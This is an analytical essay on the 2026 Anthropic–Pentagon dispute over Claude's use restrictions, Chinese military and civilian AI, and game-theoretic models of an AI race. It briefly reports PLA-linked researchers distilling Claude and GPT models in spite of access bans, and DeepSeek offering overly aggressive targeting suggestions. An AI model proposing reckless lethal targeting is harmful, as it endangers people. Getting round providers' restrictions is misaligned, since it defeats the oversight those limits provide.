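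At the hearing in May, two of the judges worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI are also opaque, so this worry can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She dissented in September.

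The disagreement about motive matters for other companies. If Lin is right, a company could perhaps keep its restrictions and avoid punishment by staying quiet. But on the appeals court's reading, the Pentagon acted because the talks over the restrictions had failed, so staying quiet would not have helped. That reading would make it much riskier for a government supplier to restrict use at all.

### From September to December 2026

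The administration was divided by September. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". The next day, 3 September, Michael posted that the company was still designated a supply chain risk. Both remarks appear in Curi (2026), *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Other agencies had become interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding weaknesses in software. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun using it around April.

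On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

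In early December the request was apparently still pending and the second designation remained in force. Contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. The designation has not ruined Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

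Michael defended the designation on CNBC the next day. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post about the interview, he complains that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asks who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He is right that contractors cannot build weapons with a tool whose terms prohibit it. But his list resembles Anthropic's published 2023 policy more than its position in the negotiations, where it had agreed to drop every restriction except the two bans.

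### How each side used China and autocracy

Trump and Hegseth did not mention China when they announced the break with Anthropic. They wrote about the Constitution, the president's authority as commander-in-chief and the safety of American troops. Their main complaint was that a company had tried to overrule the government, which they could have said even if the United States had no rival in AI. The January memorandum refers to a race with unnamed adversaries as background, and China is named only in the account of Michael's views.

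Amodei also argued from the danger of autocracy, but he worried about what democracies might do to themselves. In his January essay he wanted to "draw a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". In his statement of 26 February he wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". This is consistent with his 2024 "entente" proposal, since he wants democracies to win and to remain freer than their opponents.

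Some people who follow the competition with China closely took Anthropic's side. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, joined the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation in a brief supporting the company. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the hosts and guests also discussed how China benefits from the blacklisting.

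China could benefit from the designation. Anthropic had banned two uses of Claude, but the Pentagon could still use it for intelligence, cyber operations and much else. The designation was meant to end those uses too. Hegseth had also ordered that the armed forces receive the newest models within 30 days, and the Pentagon then excluded one of the companies that make them.

The Pentagon's best reply is that it could replace Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The figure comes from the Pentagon, which wanted to show that it did not need the company. If the figure is right, losing Claude disrupted the military's work for some months but did no lasting damage to its capability. In that case, Anthropic's narrower refusal had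 hardly endangered America's lead over China either. On 27 February, Trump wrote both that Anthropic was putting national security in jeopardy and that "we don't need it".

### OpenAI's terms and the pressure on other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it was untrue. He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence.

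OpenAI describes the terms differently. In a statement on 8 July, it said that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these terms and adds that OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon granted it both of the limits over which it had broken with Anthropic, as well as one on high-stakes automated decisions.

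One possible explanation is that OpenAI's bans have less effect than they appear to. A ban that covers only what the law already forbids is compatible with "any lawful use". OpenAI's July principles also don't require human approval of each action, so they may allow a weapon that picks its own targets within preset limits, which many people would call autonomous. Lin's explanation is that the Pentagon objected less to Anthropic's terms than to its public criticism. OpenAI's summary of its contracts is too short to show which explanation is right, and both may be.

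Less is known about the terms that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted in 2026. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was testing their models and OpenAI's as replacements for Claude on classified systems. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that they were more accommodating, but he was bargaining at the time and had reason to exaggerate how easily he could replace Claude.

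The evidence that Anthropic's refusal led its rivals to accept worse terms is weak. Hegseth had ordered the clause for all AI contracts seven weeks before the break, so the other companies would have faced the same demand if Anthropic had agreed. If his remark about the vendors was true, they were also willing to do without such limits before Anthropic's final refusal. The refusal did increase the reward for agreeing, because it opened the Pentagon's classified work to whoever could replace Claude.

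The designation also made it riskier to refuse. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington. Several industry lobby groups also filed in support, including the CCIA, which had earlier used the China argument against antitrust bills. Much of the industry was evidently uneasy about the Pentagon's power to punish a supplier, even as some companies competed for the business Anthropic had lost.

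Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because competition among American suppliers gave him alternatives. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits in February, he would have had to accept the limits, make do with other models or try to compel four companies at once.

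## What China is observed to be doing in civilian and military AI

Hegseth, OpenAI and Google all wrote about a race or global competition in AI, but they said little about what China was doing. They could have meant that Chinese models are close behind American ones, that China's armed forces are building AI weapons without the limits American companies set, or that China is racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people). Evidence about one of these claims does little to settle the others, because a government with no interest in AGI might still buy thousands of autonomous drones.

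### Plans and money for AGI

The Chinese government's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government wants all kinds of industries to adopt AI, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, it does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". If the government expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world, it would probably have written something stronger, or nothing at all if it wanted to keep its project secret.

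Such a project would be hard to hide, however. American companies mostly pursue AGI by training ever larger models, which takes enormous computing power, so a government in a hurry would have to concentrate its scarce chips in a few places. Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, also saw no sign of a Chinese "Manhattan Project". They described policies that supply computing power and data to both large and small companies. In the United States, by contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on China, recommended a crash programme for AGI in 2024, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

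Chinese companies also have much less money. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers competed on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. These comparisons exclude Chinese state spending.

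Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party sees AI "in a very instrumental way", asking what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals in the next five years. China's top economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed economies without giving global dominance to whoever had them first. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because people who believe it may start such a race.

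Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China essay and the study behind Transformer's article, so the two do not confirm each other independently. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, which is some evidence that China is racing. Companies are also the ones trying to build AGI in the United States. If their efforts amount to an American race, the absence of a Chinese state programme doesn't prove that China has stayed out of it. The better reason for doubt is that Chinese companies lack the money and chips to compete in the American way. Some prominent Chinese scientists also reject the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both argue that AGI needs a body to act in the physical world.

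According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods will probably not be enough to reach it. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI, and this is hard to rule out. The advisers could change their minds if American models kept improving, and the government could then change its priorities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes only that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". An American crash programme would give Beijing a reason to start racing, although China would still be short of chips.

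### The gap between Chinese and American models

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, judged in a December 2025 letter that China was behind the United States in AI, "but not by years". He had no doubt that American reasoning models were more sophisticated than those of DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the letter. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rate the Chinese models higher, and say that Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched the best Western models when they came out in 2024. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Commission, takes a position in between. She finds that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap and can innovate close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power.

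These are expert judgements, and none of them gives the gap in months. Abiri's figures are more exact and show that the gap had almost closed by February 2025, but they are old for such a fast-moving field. Any single number would also depend on the test, since a Chinese model might equal an American one at translation and be far behind it at long programming tasks. Analysts can count an enemy's aircraft, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes assessments of AI as imprecise and frequently wrong.

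Figures on adoption are more striking. According to War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), Chinese models handled 1% of the world's AI workload in late 2024 and 30% a year later, and people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Luong notes that Chinese developers usually publish their models for anyone to download and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. A cheap model can be popular without being the best, so these figures don't show that China is about to take the lead in capability. They do support Nick Clegg's worry about whose models the world will build on.

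Chips are China's clearest weakness. *Κίνα* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, summarises the US-China Commission's annual report of November 2026. The commission judged the AI chips of the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon inferior to the advanced products of Nvidia and AMD. It also found that China was trying to evade American export controls, and Reuters had identified Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, from Syria's state news agency SANA, reports the commission's further finding that, despite large investments, China still had difficulty making the most advanced processors, memory and chipmaking equipment, and replacing the software that Nvidia's chips rely on.

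Chinese developers make up for part of this by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні describes some of the cases in *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*. A PLA unit linked to military intelligence and cyber operations wanted a model that could handle sensitive program code inside military networks, where it could not use a foreign system. It used GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to write short descriptions of code and then trained a Chinese model on them. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close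 ties to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media.

Experts told Reuters that a distilled model picks up only some of the original's abilities. Distillation costs little and can keep a developer close behind its rivals, but it is a poor way to overtake them. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China or to companies that Beijing controls, so researchers there got around a restriction much as ChatBIT's developers did. Whether the Pentagon may use Claude for any lawful purpose does not affect their ability to distill it, though better security against distillation and tighter chip controls might.

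### "Intelligentized" warfare in PLA tenders

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the PLA in three stages: mechanisation, which brought in advanced machinery; informatisation, which connects forces through networks and data; and intelligentisation, which adds AI. The PLA is now working on the last two at the same time. The Pentagon thinks China's main theory of war is "system destruction warfare", in which an army wins by paralysing its opponent with strikes on the communication networks, sensors and command posts that let its forces fight together. AI is supposed to find those weak points and help hit them before the enemy can react.

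An army's purchases are better evidence of what it is doing than its doctrine, which only shows what it would like to do. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 tenders from 2023 and 2024 in which PLA units described what they wanted and invited companies to bid.

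The PLA asked for AI in nearly every kind of military work. It wanted AI to detect ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, and combine data from many sensors to locate targets. One unit sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, tools to make and detect deepfakes, and cameras that recognise people by the way they walk. Many requests targeted American strengths, especially the navy and satellites.

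Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the budgets were small, and companies often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers conclude that many of the projects were experiments and that the PLA did not expect much from any one of them. Public tenders suit such experiments because they reach companies that have never worked for the military, but a government would not use them to order secret weapons. The collection therefore probably has a larger share of trials, and a smaller share of weapons, than Chinese military AI as a whole.

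Other researchers have also counted procurement notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines the contracts the PLA awarded. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the Dutch-founded data company Datenna, draws on a larger archive. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, focuses on one developer.

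| Study | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023 to 2024 | Tenders for AI or autonomous technology | More than 9,000 |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023 to 2024 | Contract awards for AI or autonomous technology | 2,857 |
| Datenna | 2020 to 2025 | Tenders flagged by the Chinese keywords for "smart" and "intelligence" | 1,617 |
| Jamestown Foundation | About six months of 2025 | Notices asking for tools based on DeepSeek's models | Dozens |

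Datenna covered more years than Probasco and colleagues at CSET but found less than a fifth as many tenders, mostly because the two used different definitions. Datenna flagged notices by two keywords, while the CSET researchers also used language models to sort them and included areas such as data collection, virtual reality and robotics. Someone who wants to make the Chinese programme look large or small can choose whichever count suits them, so these totals should not be used to measure Chinese military strength.

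The contracts also look small in value. The 2,090 awards for which McFaul and colleagues found values totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 alone. That does not prove that the United States spends more, because the Chinese total excludes everything secret and the Pentagon's request covers far more than small public contracts. The trend is a little more informative. The PLA published 1,039 AI awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

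Tenders also can't show whether the systems worked. Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how well the systems performed or whether the PLA adopted them. They withhold references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check their translations or their choice of examples.

### Exercises, parades and spending

Evidence that the PLA uses AI outside the laboratory comes from exercises and displays. According to SANA, the US-China Commission reported that PLA exercises in 2026 included AI that recognised targets, distributed fire among weapons and supported commanders' decisions, and crewed and uncrewed systems working together. China also showed a drone swarm system called Atlas, autonomous underwater vehicles, and Jiutian, a large aircraft that releases and coordinates small drones. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement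 documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a September 2025 parade where China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets.

The machines shown in parades and exercises are real, so they are stronger evidence than a request for bids. But governments hold parades to impress, and drones in exercises face little serious jamming. Chinese researchers complain of a shortage of varied, realistic data for training uncrewed systems to perceive their surroundings. China's forces have no recent war to learn from, but the commission suggested that Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine could help make up for the shortage of data.

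The Pentagon is more alarmed about the PLA as a whole. Its annual report of December 2025 called the recent Chinese build-up "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). A year later, a Washington defence consultancy estimated that China was spending more on military equipment than the United States (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). Both reports give Americans good reason to take the PLA seriously. But a build-up of military equipment consists mostly of ships, missiles and aircraft, and an American company's rule about its chatbot does not prevent China from building those.

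### DeepSeek, Qwen and military-civil fusion

The PLA gets many of its language models from ordinary Chinese companies. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes tenders for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range (a simulated network for practising hacking and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Other tenders called for DeepSeek to translate, analyse flight paths, command groups of uncrewed vehicles, or help with propaganda and "psychological attack".

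In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a brief syndicated summary. What they discussed is unknown. The committees also found more mundane projects, such as writing medical records. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of American government work, so they had a reason to stress the military connection.

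Some Chinese military researchers are enthusiastic about DeepSeek because it runs on Chinese chips, which would free the PLA from foreign suppliers. Others, in papers that the Jamestown Foundation reviewed, reported results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, tests too small to be conclusive, and dangerous tactical suggestions, including overly aggressive assignment of targets. They also worried that nobody could explain how a model had reached a decision about killing. Anthropic gave much the same reasons for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but it made that limit a condition of sale, while the Chinese researchers only published their concerns.

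The PLA still wants American hardware. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. American law bars the export of these chips to China. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Many other tenders they collected require domestic technology, so they do not claim to know how much the PLA depends on American chips.

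Military-civil fusion is Beijing's name for its policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. President Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy, though officials have used the term less in public in recent years. The award notices look more like ordinary procurement, although the name may suggest that the army can take whatever a company makes. In the two years that McFaul and colleagues studied, 3,789 organisations bid for AI contracts and 1,560 won at least one. Companies had good reasons to bid, since military suppliers can get subsidies, higher margins and later contracts that are not open to everyone.

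State firms and institutes with old ties to the military still lead, and made up eleven of the fifteen biggest contract winners. However, almost three quarters of the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts were companies that declared no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek. The CSET researchers classified companies by what the companies said about themselves, and many probably have indirect ties to the state. The researchers are also unsure whether military-civil fusion brought the private companies in, or whether they would have sold to the PLA anyway once they had something it wanted to buy.

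China now buys AI from the civilian companies that are best at it, as the Pentagon has been trying to do since Project Maven. The notices cannot show whether a Chinese company is free to refuse, because they record only the companies that bid.

### Limits on Chinese military AI

Even if Chinese developers restricted military use, their rules would have little effect on the PLA. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so a unit can run Qwen on its own servers without asking Alibaba. The clauses that Klyman found in Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies protect the state rather than restrict it. An American company can refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win in at least one court, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the PLA.

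The Chinese state also sets limits for itself. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's official newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026 for phrases that leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He found them in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. Most of the increase reflects the newspaper's greater interest in AI, since its articles on the subject rose from 967 to 2,513 between those years, but the number of articles insisting on human command grew slightly faster.

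Lim counted keywords and did not interpret each article. As he points out, nothing appears in the newspaper without official approval, so the articles show the position the institution has committed itself to, not what officers believe. The position has a practical purpose as well as a moral one, because someone has to be accountable for the outcome of a battle, and a machine cannot be. But newspaper articles do not bind commanders, and it is unclear how much a commander decides if an AI system finds the targets, ranks them and proposes the strike.

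The PLA may, however, be tempted to give machines more authority than the limits set out in its newspaper permit, to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the most senior generals. Only one of the six members whom Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remained, and he had never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks that Xi distrusts his officers and hopes that machines will make up for their failings. Probasco and colleagues also note that the PLA sees AI as a way to compensate for its officers' weaknesses.

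At United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018, Chinese delegates supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined such weapons so narrowly that hardly any system would qualify. Under their definition, a weapon counts only if nobody can stop it once it has started and it learns and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets but had an off switch would remain legal under such a ban. The commitment is weak, but it does not support the claim that China recognises no limits at all. The United States has not accepted a binding ban either.

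### Which claims the evidence supports

Americans who think China is racing to AGI have little evidence for it so far. Chinese models are probably close behind American ones, although China has worse chips and relies partly on copying. The best-supported claim is that China is developing military AI, though not that it is doing so "without limits". The PLA is trying AI in almost every part of its work, can use the best Chinese commercial models, and has begun using some of the resulting systems in exercises. It is unknown how many of these systems are ready for war.

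The argument for dropping use restrictions depends mainly on the claim that American forces will face a Chinese army equipped with AI. Refuting the claim that there is a race to AGI therefore weakens Aschenbrenner's case but not this simpler argument.

Defenders of dropping limits on military AI also say that China will build it whatever America does, and the timing gives them some support. The PLA was already publishing AI tenders in 2023, when OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all still had restrictions of some kind. Those restrictions evidently did not persuade China to hold back. But China had no reason to see them as American restraint, because the Pentagon had been using AI since Project Maven and was developing more of it with other suppliers. Many of the tenders are aimed at American ships and satellites, so Chinese planners clearly do pay attention to what the United States has.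 They might have bought less AI if the American armed forces had also bought less, but no one has tested this.

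## Theory: the security dilemma and models of an AI race

Political scientists have worked out when one country's arming is likely to depend on its rival's. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps to show how much each side's beliefs about the other matter. This work clarifies what someone has to believe about China for the case against use restrictions to hold, though it cannot predict what China will do.

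### Offence, defence and telling weapons apart

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He traced it to the lack of a world government that could protect states from one another. Each state has to acquire power for its own safety, and the others can't be sure what it wants the power for.

In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Suppose a country can cancel each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces by spending fifty cents on defence. Both countries can then afford to be safe at the same time. If it takes two dollars, a country feels safe only when it is much stronger than its rival, so both can't feel safe at once. When attacking is easy, striking first in a crisis also brings an advantage, so waiting becomes dangerous.

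Jervis's other condition was whether a country can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fortresses are no use for invading, so a country that builds only fortresses shows that it wants to keep what it has. Tanks can be used to defend or invade, so a neighbour learns little about their owner's aims by counting them. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and countries can't tell the two kinds of weapon apart, because a peaceful country then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor.

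### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two accounts of rivalry. In the spiral model, both sides want only security. Each thinks its own weapons are obviously defensive, so it takes the other's response as proof of hostility and arms further. Firmness frightens such a rival more, so the better policy is to reassure it. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for weakness. Restraint then invites a challenge, so the better policy is to be strong and visibly willing to fight. People who favour reassurance tend to cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while people who favour firmness tend to cite the appeasement of Hitler.

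The same behaviour often fits both models, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. The PLA issued tenders for AI to find American ships and disrupt American satellites. An army that planned to seize Taiwan would do this, and so would one that feared an American attack. Choosing between the models takes evidence about China's aims, which procurement notices don't provide.

In its 2021 report, the NSCAI reasoned from the deterrence model when it dismissed Chinese promises on autonomous weapons, and from the spiral model when it hoped that an American pledge on nuclear launches would reassure rivals.

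The premise that China will build military AI whatever America does fits neither model well. In the spiral model, American arming leads China to build more, and in the deterrence model, American weakness emboldens it. Someone who thinks the Chinese programme is fixed can still want American weapons to deter an attack, but they can't claim that lifting a company's ban will discourage China from arming.

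### How AI fits the conditions

It is very hard to tell offensive AI from defensive AI. A model that finds software weaknesses can help an army repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and both a bank and an air force can use it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. Inspectors verifying limits on military AI would have to examine a country's armed forces and companies so closely that they would learn its secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable.

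Chinese planners have little reason to be reassured when a company bars its model from weapons work. The company can permit weapons work in a private contract despite its public policy, and Anthropic could not enforce its bans once it had delivered Claude to the Pentagon. Dropping such a rule therefore removes little reassurance. A public order to remove all such rules, like Hegseth's, may alarm China more than the loss of any single one.

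Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung apply the security dilemma to advanced AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that because AI is hard to measure, two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. Satellites can photograph a fleet of drones, for example, but not the software that decides whether a drone may choose its own targets. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger, because a country may not know that its rival has compromised its systems.

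Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it could help invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear strike. James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, doubts that AI would let an attacker disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker can never test such a strike in reality. His argument is persuasive about nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that drones or cyberattacks favour the defender. A government might also attack first in a crisis because it wrongly believed that its deterrent was about to fail.

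Rendall and colleagues conclude that even if China isn't racing now, it might feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. They add that American behaviour may not yet consistently signal a race, because Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### Two games with different lessons

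Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to arm with AI or hold back, and neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers below show how much a country values each outcome. In the stag hunt, a country likes it best when both hold back. The game takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country would most like to arm while the other holds back.

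| Outcome for a country | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 3 |
| It arms alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than one half. A government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 60% expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it holds back. If speeches about a race lower its estimate to 40%, it expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from arming, so it arms even if China has done nothing in the meantime.

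In the prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and arming is worth 2 + 2*p*. Arming is better by one point whatever the value of *p*, so talk that lowers *p* does not change which choice is better.

Which game a government is in depends on what it wants, and the two sides may want different things. A government that mainly wants to be safe is in a stag hunt, and one that prefers superiority to a balance is in a prisoner's dilemma. If China wants superiority, it will arm, and the United States should arm too, even if it would prefer joint restraint. So a supporter of the China argument has to show only that China wants superiority, not that the United States does. Chinese officials can reason the same way when they read that democracies should use AI to gain a durable military advantage.

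Talk of a race can also change the payoffs. If it persuades a government that holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −1 instead of 1, restraint in the stag hunt is the better choice only when *p* exceeds three quarters. If it persuades the government that arming alone would be worth more than joint restraint, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Both calculations assume a single decision, but armies buy AI year after year. In a prisoner's dilemma that the players expect to repeat indefinitely, restraint can last if each player knows the other will punish a breach and both care enough about the future. They also have to be able to detect a breach, which is difficult with software.

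### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race deals with accidents, not attacks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They made these assumptions:

- Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and it chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
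- Precautions cost speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. With enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

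Suppose two teams each know how capable both are, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth at most *s* − *d* to the runner-up, because its AI would have at most that chance of working. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *d*/*e*, or to 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

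With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 while the technology and the lead stay the same, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. If enmity falls further, to 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

The claim that a Chinese lead would be much worse for the world than an American one is a claim about enmity, and someone who comes to believe it will accept more danger to stop China from winning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote about this with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the paper recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. Armstrong and colleagues don't claim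 that enmity is always mistaken. If a rival's victory really would be as bad as a disaster, a 70% risk may be the best a team can do. But their result implies that exaggerating how bad it would be leads teams to accept more danger than they otherwise would.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their derivation also suggests that the runner-up's matters most, because the leader cuts its precautions in response to what the runner-up might do. If America leads, American hostility to China makes the race more dangerous mainly by making China more afraid of an American victory. Talk of lasting American military superiority could add to that fear.

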